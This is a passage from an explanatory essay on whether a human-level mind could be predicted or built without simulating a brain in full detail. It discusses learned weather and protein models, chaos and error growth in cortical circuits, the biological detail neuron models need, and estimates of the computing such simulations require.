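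Fernando Rosas and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Software in the Natural World* (2024). Their guiding comparison is with software, which a programmer can understand and predict without knowing about the voltages in the chip. One of their conditions is informational closure. If X is the detailed state and Z is the summary, the summary is informationally closed when

I(Xₜ ; Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ) = 0

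If a summary of a system is closed, someone who knows the present summary could not predict the next one any better by learning all the underlying detail. This matters for the no-shortcut premise because, if a brain had a closed summary that included the behaviour of interest, the remaining detail would not help predict that behaviour.

McKenzie likewise treats a level of description as well defined when it has closure. But closure alone is a weak requirement, because a summary that never changes always meets it, as the blank summary of Rule 110 did. One also has to show that the summary includes something worth predicting. Rosas and colleagues tested their approach on models from statistical physics and computational neuroscience whose rules they knew. In a living brain, researchers can record only a small part of the detailed state, so they can't check directly that the rest adds nothing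 to the prediction. A closed summary may also take many steps to run, because closure doesn't limit how complicated the summary's own rule is.

### Learned weather forecasts

A learned surrogate predicts a system's behaviour from records of its past behaviour, without an explicit theory. Weather is a demanding test because conventional forecasts come from some of the most sophisticated simulations in science. These simulations use equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each grid cell changes over short time steps.

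GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a neural network with about 37 million weights and no equations of atmospheric physics. It takes the state of the global atmosphere now and six hours ago, on a quarter-degree grid, and predicts the state six hours from now. Running it 40 times, feeding each output back in, gives a ten-day forecast. DeepMind trained it on 39 years of past weather and compared it with the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time. It took less than a minute on one specialised chip, whereas the conventional forecast takes about an hour on a supercomputer.

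A single forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is, so forecasters also run ensembles, sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. GenCast, a DeepMind model from 2024, generates ensembles for up to 15 days ahead. It beat the European Centre's ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures and took about eight minutes on one chip to produce each forecast. The European Centre began running its own learned model alongside its physics-based system in February 2025, and estimates that the learned model uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as the physics-based one.

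Machine-learning weather models still move forward in time, in steps of six or twelve hours, but they don't calculate the physics or the many shorter steps in between. They rely on simulation indirectly, because their training data come from a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and a similar process usually supplies the starting state for each forecast. Once those data exist, the models can forecast the weather ten days ahead without another physical simulation of the atmosphere.

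The main weakness of learned weather models is weather unlike anything in their training data. In 2025 Sun and colleagues removed all the strongest tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) from a model's training data, then tested it on category 5 storms. It consistently underestimated their strength. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there from what it had learned elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues, also in 2025, compared leading learned models with the European Centre's physics-based forecast on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based forecast did better, and the learned models tended to underestimate how far the records would be broken. The physics-based forecast uses equations for the motion of air, which still apply in unrecorded conditions where patterns learned from past weather may not hold.

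### Protein structures without folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Simulating the folding atom by atom is possible but takes a great deal of computation. In 2011 Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate 12 small proteins that fold unusually fast. They had to cover about 0.1 to 1 millisecond of real time for each. Many proteins are much larger and take far longer to fold.

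AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind described in 2021, predicts a protein's final shape from its amino acid sequence without simulating how it folds. It compares the sequence with related proteins from other organisms. Two positions that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to suit the other. A neural network that DeepMind trained on shapes from laboratory experiments uses such clues to predict the position of every atom. In a 2020 competition on structures that the entrants had not seen, its median error for the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entrant.

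AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, but not the route by which it folds or how long that takes, which a simulation could show. In 2022, Outeiral and colleagues tried to extract folding routes from several structure predictors and found that the routes matched experimental data worse than a simple baseline that ignored the details of the structure. AlphaFold is also unreliable for proteins that switch between shapes, and for predicting how a small mutation affects a protein's stability. BioEmu, a Microsoft model from 2025, begins to close some of these gaps by generating a range of shapes for a protein, but its training data included more than 200 milliseconds of molecular simulation, so building it still required simulating the parts.

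### Which questions have shortcuts

Whether a complex system can be predicted without simulating its parts depends on what one wants to know. Predicting the exact state of every cell in an irregular cellular automaton after many steps probably allows only modest savings over running it. A shortcut is much more likely when many different detailed histories lead to the same answer. For example, two copies of a protein move through different sequences of positions and still end up in the same shape. In the cellular automaton Rule 146, very different arrangements of cells can have the same summary, and therefore the same large-scale future. It is therefore false that all emergent behaviour can be predicted only by simulating the parts.

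A defender could still make the narrower claim that intelligence in particular resembles the centre column of Rule 30. That may be true of the exact timing of every neural spike over the next minute. It is much less plausible for problem-solving, since two people whose brains differ in billions of details will usually agree on the answer to a sum.

Arithmetic is an easy case because it has a known procedure. Nobody has a comparable procedure for recognising a face or judging an argument, and von Neumann may have been right that no short description of such abilities exists. But a computational shortcut doesn't need a short description. GraphCast replaces a long calculation with 37 million numbers that nobody could write down as a neat theory of the weather. A shortcut to intelligence could similarly be far too long for anyone to read and still need much less computation than simulating a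 brain.

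## Whether small errors ruin a simulation of a brain

Someone who has to simulate a system's parts must still decide how exact the simulation needs to be. According to the fidelity premise, it must be both very detailed and very accurate. The usual reason for requiring accuracy is that, if the brain is chaotic, a tiny error in one simulated neuron will eventually change the activity of all the others.

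### Chaos and the Lyapunov exponent

A system is chaotic when tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If two copies of it start a very small distance d₀ apart, their distance after n steps is roughly

dₙ ≈ d₀ · e^(λn)

until the gap is about as large as the system allows. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences grow. It is positive in a chaotic system. If it is negative, nearby copies converge.

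A rule as simple as repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) can produce chaos. Each step multiplies a small error by the slope of the rule, |4 − 8x|, which is nearly 4 when x is close to 0 or 1 and nearly 0 when x is close to a half. Over a long run, the logarithm of this factor averages ln 2, so λ is about 0.69 and an error doubles on average at each step. After 33 steps, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ has grown by a factor of about 8.6 billion. It is then nearly as large as the whole range of x, and the forecast is no better than a guess. Better measurement helps only a little, because each extra correct digit in the starting value extends the forecast by about 3.3 steps. Forecasting 1,000 steps would take about 300 correct digits.

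The same error does not change the long-run distribution of the values. For almost every starting value, the share of values that fall below a is (2/π) arcsin √a. About 20% are below 0.1, 20% are above 0.9, and only 13% are between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone who gets the tenth digit of the starting value wrong will mispredict the fortieth value but still get these percentages right.

Chaos is also different from computational irreducibility. This rule has a shortcut, xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀), which gives the millionth value without the 999,999 before it, but one would need to know the starting value to about 300,000 digits.

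### One trajectory or typical behaviour

Weather and climate differ in the same way. We can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that learned climate models can closely match key climate statistics of detailed physical simulations, even though they learn from coarse-grained versions of the simulations' output.

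Chaos may well make it impossible to predict a particular woman's exact words, because the simulation would have to follow the exact sequence of states her brain goes through. AGI requires only the typical behaviour of a competent thinker. Even an emulation of that woman would not have to match her exact sequence of brain states. If someone could restart her own brain twice from the same state, random events at its synapses would lead to two different sequences, and she would still be the same person in both.

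However, competent thinking can depend on a long chain of steps, and one wrong step can ruin a proof. If errors grew during reasoning as they do under the rule above, a chaotic brain could not do long division.

### Turing on continuity

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered the objection that a digital computer cannot mimic a nervous system in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. A digital computer is a discrete-state machine, which jumps between clearly separate states. The nervous system varies continuously, and a small error about the size of an incoming nerve impulse may make a large difference to the outgoing one.

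Turing replied with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what a differential analyser would type, but it could give the right sort of answer. If asked for π, the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 55%, 19% and 6%. An interrogator who saw only the typed answers would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

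This reply works as long as the goal is typical behaviour, as it was in Turing's imitation game, where a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. The probabilities must still be about right, because a computer that usually answered 3.3 would be easy to catch, however precisely it calculated.

Turing's account of discrete states also helps to explain how exact reasoning survives small errors. He observed that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Discrete-state machines lack this sensitivity, because a disturbance too small to change the machine's state has no later effect. Written symbols protect people's reasoning in the same way. In long division, a badly written but legible 7 does not affect the next line, although a wrong digit does, which is why people check their work.

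### What one extra spike does

London, Roth and colleagues (2010) measured how strongly living cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, amplifies a small disturbance (*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*). They recorded from inside single neurons in the part of rat cortex that handles whisker touch, and estimated that one extra spike in a neuron causes about 28 more among the neurons it connects to. Inhibition stops this activity from growing uncontrollably, but the extra spikes still disturb other cells' voltages, and the disturbance carries no information about the outside world.

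London and colleagues concluded that the cortex could compute reliably in only two ways. It could use a rate code, in which the number of spikes carries the information and their exact timing doesn't matter, or it could produce very large, fast jumps in voltage that stand out from the noise. They rarely saw such jumps, so they judged that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code. If they are right, a simulation can get the timing of most individual spikes wrong and still reproduce what the cortex computes.

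Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, used a detailed Blue Brain Project model of a small piece of the same region of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. The model includes random events inside cells. Most importantly, synapses often fail to release any chemical when a spike arrives. The researchers saved the model's complete state and restarted it twice from that state, changing only the random numbers, which nobody could do in an animal. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as they would in two unrelated runs.

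They then fixed the random events, so that any divergence had to come from the network itself. The activity of the whole circuit eventually changed when they added a single spike to one neuron, or when they applied a current so weak that it shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds. The circuit was chaotic even without noise, and the noise made it diverge faster.

Runs of the model differed less when the circuit received input. Nolte and colleagues repeatedly gave it the same spikes, recorded from a live animal's thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex. The overall pattern of firing looked almost identical across runs, and a small group of neurons fired at nearly the same millisecond in each run. After a restart, the voltages still drifted apart about as quickly as before, but only until they differed as much as two responses to that input usually do. That difference was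 smaller than the difference between two stretches of spontaneous activity.

The connections between cortical neurons amplify noise, but they also help to make the response reliable. When Nolte and colleagues replaced the signals they carry with recordings of spontaneous activity, only cells close to the thalamic synapses became more reliable. Even in the cortical layer that receives most of the thalamic input, thalamic fibres supplied only 7% of the connections onto neurons, which suggests that the input did not simply overpower the circuit. Every run of the model received identical thalamic spikes, whereas a real thalamus would add variation of its own, so Nolte and colleagues treat the reliability they found as an upper limit.

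### Circuits where timing matters

Neurons do not encode all their information in their average firing rates. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings from neurons in mice that were feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of these neurons' spikes came in windows of a few milliseconds after a touch. The number of spikes per touch also varied less than it would if spikes occurred at random, and often varied as little as is mathematically possible. A model that reproduced only the average firing rate of these cells would lose most of the information about when the whisker touched something.

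Other evidence weakens the inference from irregular spikes to a pure rate code. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, a 2022 review, cites recordings in which a neuron's voltage stays quiet and then jumps sharply, as it would if many inputs arrived together. London and colleagues found such events to be rare, and the disagreement is unresolved. Irregular firing also does not prove that neurons are noisy. In a network model described in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the output neurons contain no randomness, yet their spikes look random and come at different times on each trial.

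Simulating a brain does not require extreme accuracy. If timing matters to the millisecond, the simulation needs time steps shorter than a millisecond and must respond correctly to each input, but it does not have to reproduce every spike between inputs.

### Criticality

Some neuroscientists think the cortex operates near a critical point. Suppose each spike triggers m further spikes on average. If m is less than 1, a disturbance dies out, and if m is more than 1, it grows until something stops it. At the critical point, where m is 1, activity comes in bursts of all sizes, called neuronal avalanches.

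In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* (2026), Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues tested how far a disturbance spreads in the cortex of awake mice. They used patterned light to make one neuron at a time fire extra spikes, typically one to seven, and monitored 100 to 300 of its neighbours. Across 54 stimulated neurons in six mice, about 15% of the neighbours fired more within 132 milliseconds, and fewer than 1% fired less. Using only the neighbours' activity, a trained classifier could identify the stimulated neuron far more often than chance. The response soon faded, and doubling the number of added spikes raised it by only about 15% to 23%.

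Ribeiro and colleagues also observed avalanches, and they take the two findings together as signs that the cortex is near a critical point. Avalanches alone would be weak evidence, since Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe showed in 2017 that networks away from a critical point can produce similar statistics. The fading of the response does not contradict the chaos in Nolte's model, because Ribeiro and colleagues averaged over 100 to 150 repetitions for each neuron. Averaging would hide a lasting change in spike times if the change differed on each repetition.

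If the cortex is near-critical, some errors matter a great deal. When m is below 1, one added spike leads to 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) spikes, including the original. That is 50 spikes when m is 0.98 and 100 when m is 0.99, so a 1% error in m can double or halve the size of the simulated response. Nolte and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they varied the concentration of calcium around the cells, which shifts the balance between excitation and inhibition. Responses became much more reliable as the circuit approached its critical point. Beyond that point, the whole network fired in erratic, all-or-nothing bursts, and its activity could no longer be used to tell stimuli apart.

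### Weather models that miss the butterfly effect

Nobody can yet check a simulated human brain against the original, but forecasters check weather models against real weather every day. Some of the most accurate learned weather models handle small errors unrealistically.

The butterfly effect in the atmosphere is more severe than the chaos in the rule 4x(1 − x). There, every extra digit buys the same number of steps, so better measurement could extend the forecast indefinitely. In the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, so each improvement buys less time than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement bought four days, the next two, and the next one, no amount of improvement could buy more than eight. In physics-based simulations, tiny disturbances grow quickly in storm clouds and affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks, as Selz and Craig explain in *Can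 AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*

In an earlier study, *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested a learned model called Pangu-Weather. They started several forecasts from slightly different states, shrank the differences to as little as a thousandth of their original size, and compared the results with those of a physics-based model. In Pangu-Weather, errors grew at much the same slow rate however small they were initially, as if better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. When the differences were as large as today's measurement errors, however, the growth was mostly realistic. Saima May Sidik explained in the magazine *Eos* that those measurement errors are still so large that the butterfly effect hardly matters in practice.

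Newer models have the same weakness. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones over time, but the models did not properly reproduce the rapid early growth of the smallest errors. The test covered only one five-day period, in June 2021.

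Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data, which omit the small, fast motions that let tiny errors grow. They trained 12 identically designed networks on a toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. In networks trained on all the variables at the shortest time step, errors grew rapidly in a way that resembled the butterfly effect. But these networks' forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on slow variables alone at longer intervals. The networks trained on slow variables alone were still chaotic, but their Lyapunov exponent was about an eighth of the true value.

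Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version behaves more like a physical model when its starting state changes slightly, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Missing data may not explain the whole difference, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and each step adds its own error. The toy atmosphere supports the missing-data explanation more strongly, because the researchers could calculate its true rate of error growth.

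A model in which errors grow too slowly can also make a system look more predictable than it is. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting state of the learned model GraphCast until its forecast best matched a heatwave that had already happened. This cut the error at ten days by 85%, and some improvement lasted for 22.5 days. The atmosphere may be predictable for longer than two weeks, but GraphCast may instead lack the fast error growth that would prevent such a forecast.

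A model can get the growth of tiny errors badly wrong and still predict large-scale behaviour well, which matters for the argument about brains. But meteorologists already knew which large-scale variables they wanted to predict, such as wind and pressure, and nobody has a comparable list for thought.

### Random and systematic errors

Whether errors average out depends on whether they are independent. If N neurons each have an independent random error of typical size σ, the error in their average is about σ/√N. With 10,000 neurons, it is a hundredth of the error in one. If instead each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the error in the average is

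σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If the errors in different neurons have a correlation of 0.01, the average over 10,000 neurons has an error of about 0.1σ, ten times larger than if the errors were independent, and adding more neurons hardly reduces it. Averaging does not reduce an error that is the same in every neuron.

A systematic error can be much worse than a rounding error, as the rule x → 4x(1 − x) shows. Rounding each value at the tenth digit leaves the long-run distribution practically unchanged. Changing the 4 to 3.84, an error of 4% in the same direction at every step, ends the chaos, and from almost any starting value x settles into a cycle of three numbers, about 0.149, 0.488 and 0.959.

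Drugs show that brains are vulnerable to errors shared by many neurons. A typical dose of LSD, about 100 micrograms, changes a person's perception and thinking for eight hours or more. The brain copes with random synaptic failures all the time, but LSD acts on the same types of receptor in many neurons at once, so its effects do not cancel out. A simulation that left out those receptors, or set their sensitivity slightly wrong everywhere, could go wrong in the same way, and calculating to more decimal places would not help.

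A dose of LSD is small by weight, but its effect on the receptors is large from the start, so it is not an example of chaos, in which an imperceptible difference grows into a large one. Modellers could therefore look for an error with an effect this large by comparing a simulated patch of cortex with real tissue, long before anyone simulated a whole brain. The receptors would have to be active during the comparison, because a model can match resting tissue well and still lack a signalling system that the tissue was not using.

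## How much biological detail a brain model needs and what it costs

A brain simulation can work despite many small random errors but still fail if it leaves out something the brain relies on. Modellers could guard against this by including everything, but each extra kind of detail requires more computing and more measurements. The fidelity premise therefore becomes more demanding as the necessary detail extends from whole cells towards single molecules.

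### From firing rates to molecules

The simplest model of a neuron is a rate unit, which represents only the cell's average firing rate, not its individual spikes. It works much like a unit in an artificial neural network.

An integrate-and-fire model adds the spikes. Its voltage V follows the equation

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R · I(t)

where I is the current from the synapses, R is the resistance of the cell's membrane and V₀ is the resting voltage. Input pushes the voltage up or down, and it then leaks back towards rest, with τ setting the speed. If τ is 20 milliseconds, 37% of an input's effect remains after 20 milliseconds and 8% after 50. Whenever V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. Inputs that arrive together can therefore make the cell fire when the same inputs, spread out over time, would not. A rate unit misses this difference.

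In an integrate-and-fire model, the programmer has to add the spike by hand. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of 1952, based on experiments with squid nerve fibres, produces it from the flow of ions:

C · dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three terms after I are a sodium current, a potassium current and a general leak. Each g is the maximum conductance for that current, and each E is the voltage at which that current is zero. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels are open. Each has its own equation, which depends on V. A rise in voltage opens sodium channels, which raises the voltage further and starts the spike. The sodium channels then shut, potassium channels open and the voltage falls. Because the model includes the channels, it can predict what happens when a drug or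 a mutation alters them.

These models usually treat the neuron as a single point. A real neuron receives most of its input on dendrites, long branches that can carry thousands of synapses. A multi-compartment model divides the branches into short segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and calculates the current between neighbouring segments. The effect of a synapse then depends on where it is and on what nearby synapses are doing. Molecular models also track the concentrations of proteins and other chemicals inside the cell or, at the extreme, the position of every molecule. They can therefore represent slower processes, such as the chemistry that strengthens a synapse during learning.

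Most of these models fit one of the eleven levels of detail in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. Rate models are at level 3, integrate-and-fire models at level 4 and compartment models at level 5. Levels 6 to 9 add chemistry, and level 10 tracks single molecules. The roadmap assumes that beyond some level, finer detail stops affecting larger-scale behaviour. For example, a simple rule for a synapse's strength might replace a simulation of its chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

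In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants put the necessary level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute drew the required level at random from a range centred on detailed electrophysiology, because the workshop's opinion was the best guide available.

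### Copying one neuron

The number of simple units needed to copy a detailed neuron is a measure of how much a single unit leaves out. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) used this measure in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* on a multi-compartment model of a rat cortical pyramidal cell, a large branching neuron. They sent random spikes to the model's synapses and trained artificial networks to predict its output from the same spikes, millisecond by millisecond. As a check, they first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, which a single artificial unit could copy.

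Modelling the pyramidal cell required a network of seven layers with 128 units each. This network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and another in which it did not, the network assigned a higher spike probability to the first 99.1% of the time. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the researchers' own centre, equates one cortical neuron with about 600 to 900 simple units.

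Most of this complexity came from one type of receptor. An NMDA receptor passes little current unless a chemical signal arrives while the membrane around it is already partly excited. Neighbouring synapses that are active together therefore amplify one another, and the effect lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA current and left the faster, simpler AMPA receptors, a network with one layer of 128 units copied the cell about as well as a seven-layer network had copied the intact cell. In a separate test, four units were enough to copy a single dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses.

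The experiment measured how large a deep network has to be to copy one neuron. It doesn't show that each neuron contributes as much to intelligence as a deep network of several hundred units. A cheap chip can multiply two ten-digit numbers in a fraction of a second, while a person with 86 billion neurons needs several minutes with pencil and paper. Copying the chip's arithmetic would take a very large number of neurons, but that doesn't make the chip more intelligent than the person.

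The random inputs also had no meaning, so the experiment could not show which of the cell's possible computations a brain uses. ELSC leaves that question to future work. Beniaguev and colleagues also propose that learning in a real neuron would correspond to changes in only the network's input layer. The later layers represent the cell's fixed physics, so most of the seven layers would store nothing the animal had learned.

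The size of the network needed to copy a neuron depends on what it has to reproduce. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a 2023 review, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that a two-layer network could predict the output of a pyramidal neuron model. Such earlier studies predicted the average firing rate, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues used seven layers to predict individual spikes. They describe seven layers as an upper limit, since a smaller network that their training failed to find might do as well. The species matters too. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) reports that networks of a given size copied models of human neurons less accurately than models of rat neurons.

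The copy, a learned surrogate for a single cell, contained no ion channels or dendrites and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) discusses later work that replaces detailed neurons with artificial networks to speed up simulations of large circuits. So even if dendrites matter, a brain simulation may not have to solve the equations for every segment of them. But a surrogate can reproduce only what the detailed model contains, so if that model leaves out a slow chemical process, the surrogate will too.

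### Many settings, one rhythm

Even with the right kind of model, researchers have to find its parameter values, such as the strength of each synapse. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how precise these values must be for a small circuit in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order. They modelled the circuit with three neurons and seven synapses, chose five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

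About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. The researchers compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. They used the recordings to set a range for each feature, and 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, fell within all 15 ranges. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength tested, from zero to a value large enough to control the receiving cell almost completely. The seventh nearly always had to be weak. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce the rhythm with suitable synapses.

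Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether real lobsters differ this much and ask whether a large collection of models is the right kind of evidence. Prinz and colleagues do cite measurements from living cells, in which the density of a channel in the same identified neuron varies severalfold between animals. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, describe a likely reason. Neurons adjust their channels and synapses to keep their activity near a target level, so circuits with different components can behave alike. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports a set of simpler model circuits with similar rhythms, in which seven of 15 parameters covered more than 94% of their allowed range.

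If a lobster's circuit works with so many different settings, a simulation does not need the exact strength of every synapse. But this range also makes the model harder to fit, because modellers can't tell from a recording of the rhythm which of those settings the animal has. A model with the wrong settings may match the recording and then fail when conditions change. Modellers also can't choose values freely, because 97.8% of the combinations failed to match the lobsters.

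The values also have to be compatible with one another, so averaging measurements from several animals can produce a model that behaves incorrectly. In 2002, Jorge Golowasch and colleagues collected many versions of a model neuron that fired one spike per burst, but a model with the average channel densities of those versions fired three spikes per burst.

It is harder to build a model that works across a range of temperatures. A crab's pyloric rhythm speeds up two- to threefold as the temperature rises by 15°C, but the neurons keep firing in the same order and with the same relative timing. To reproduce this, the model in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* needs suitable values for 31 conductances and 24 temperature sensitivities. The paper calls it "virtually impossible" to find a working set at random, but an automated search found some. The problem is therefore solvable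 for a circuit of three model neurons, but a mammal's brain has tens of millions of neurons or more.

A map of the wiring, or connectome, would provide only some of the missing numbers. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) reports that a version of the same circuit tolerated changes in its synapses better than changes in its cells' ion channels. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopy, the usual way to map a connectome, shows synapses but very little about ion channels. If other circuits resemble this one, a connectome leaves out the numbers that must be most accurate.

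The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who attended the 2007 workshop, makes a related criticism in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014). He says Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap concentrated on scanning the brain's structure and did not deal with system identification, which means working out how an unknown system operates. He considers this fundamental to determining how much detail an emulation needs.

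### Neuromodulators, gap junctions, glia and electric fields

Zanichelli and colleagues call the question of which details are essential "strictly empirical". Experiments show that several features missing from most brain models can affect neurons or behaviour, but the evidence is much stronger for some features than for others.

Neuromodulators have the best case for inclusion in a brain model. In the lobster's stomach circuit, different modulators produce different rhythms from the same wiring. In 1998, Muriel Thoby-Brisson and John Simmers reported that the pyloric rhythm stopped when they cut off the circuit's modulatory input, and then returned several days later without it. A model of the intact circuit therefore needs the modulators, but a model of its recovery also needs whatever slow adjustment replaced them. The main obstacle is measuring the modulators. According to Zanichelli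 and colleagues, the commonly studied nervous systems contain hundreds of modulatory signals, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction. Computing their effects should be much easier, since a signal that changes slowly and reaches many cells at once needs few variables and few updates.

Gap junctions electrically connect the cells that set the pace of the lobster's circuit. In 2008, Ruben Van Der Giessen and colleagues studied mice that lacked the main protein in gap junctions between neurons. The mice moved normally but were worse at learning to time a movement. They had grown up without the protein, so their brains may have partly compensated. Adding a gap junction to a simulation takes only one extra current, proportional to the voltage difference between the two cells, but modellers must know where the junctions are.

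Glial cells can also influence behaviour. Young zebrafish stop swimming for a while if swimming repeatedly fails to move them forward. Yu Mu and colleagues found in 2019 that calcium builds up in certain glial cells as failures accumulate, and that disabling these cells made the fish less likely to give up. A model made only of neurons would leave out this mechanism. But the cells seem to act as a slow counter of failures, so a modeller might need only one extra variable to represent a whole group of them.

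The evidence on electric fields is weaker. Active neurons create a weak field in the surrounding fluid that acts on their neighbours. In 2011, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues showed in slices of rat cortex that such fields changed a neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt but could still shift the timing of its spikes. It is unclear whether any behaviour depends on this.

These experiments show that a complete map of neurons and synapses is not enough to predict everything an animal does. The missing feature could usually be added to a cell-level model as another current or a slowly changing variable, and none of the experiments shows that a simulation must track individual molecules. Researchers may still discover other features that matter.

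### Why the cost estimates differ so much

Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of additions, multiplications or similar operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs each second. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computing speed a simulation needs by multiplying the number of things it tracks, the number of operations each needs per time step, and the number of steps per second. Their rate model has 10¹³ connections that each need one operation 100 times a second, so it requires 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A model of every molecule has 10²⁵ molecules that each need 1,000 operations 10¹⁵ times a second, so it requires 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

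These two figures differ by 28 orders of magnitude. Tracking more things accounts for 12 of them, shorter time steps for 13 and extra operations for three. The figures are rough. For a network of spiking neurons, for example, the listed factors multiply to 10¹⁹, but the roadmap gives 10¹⁸. A tenfold error matters much less than the choice of level.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, which is closer to what AGI requires. The main estimate assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. If each spike at a synapse takes 1 to 100 operations to process, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the probability that more than 10²¹ is required below 10%. He consulted more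 than 30 experts but warns that his selection may have favoured people who expect low numbers.

| Estimate | What the computer has to do | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Match a human brain's performance on tasks | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Not estimated |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Run a rate model of a human brain (level 3) | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| | Run a spiking network (level 4) | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
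| | Add compartments and ion channels (level 5) | 10²² | 10,000 |
| | Add chemical concentrations (level 6) | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| | Add proteins and gene activity (level 7) | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| | Track every molecule (level 10) | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | Run a mouse brain with neurons of one or five compartments | About 10¹⁴ | 1 to 2 |

Carlsmith also considers a limit from physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for each operation a computer needs to match it, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough. Carlsmith finds this argument persuasive but not airtight. If it is right, a simulation at 10²⁵ FLOP/s would perform over 1,000 times as many operations as are needed to match the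 brain's abilities, and the excess would go into reproducing the brain's chemistry.

### What current computers can run

El Capitan, a supercomputer that went into service in 2024, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This exceeds the top of Carlsmith's main range and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a spiking network. Sandberg and Bostrom's compartment model would need nearly 6,000 such machines to run in real time. If learned surrogates for single neurons made it 1,000 times faster, six would be enough. A model with chemical concentrations would need nearly six million machines, and no foreseeable computer could track every molecule.

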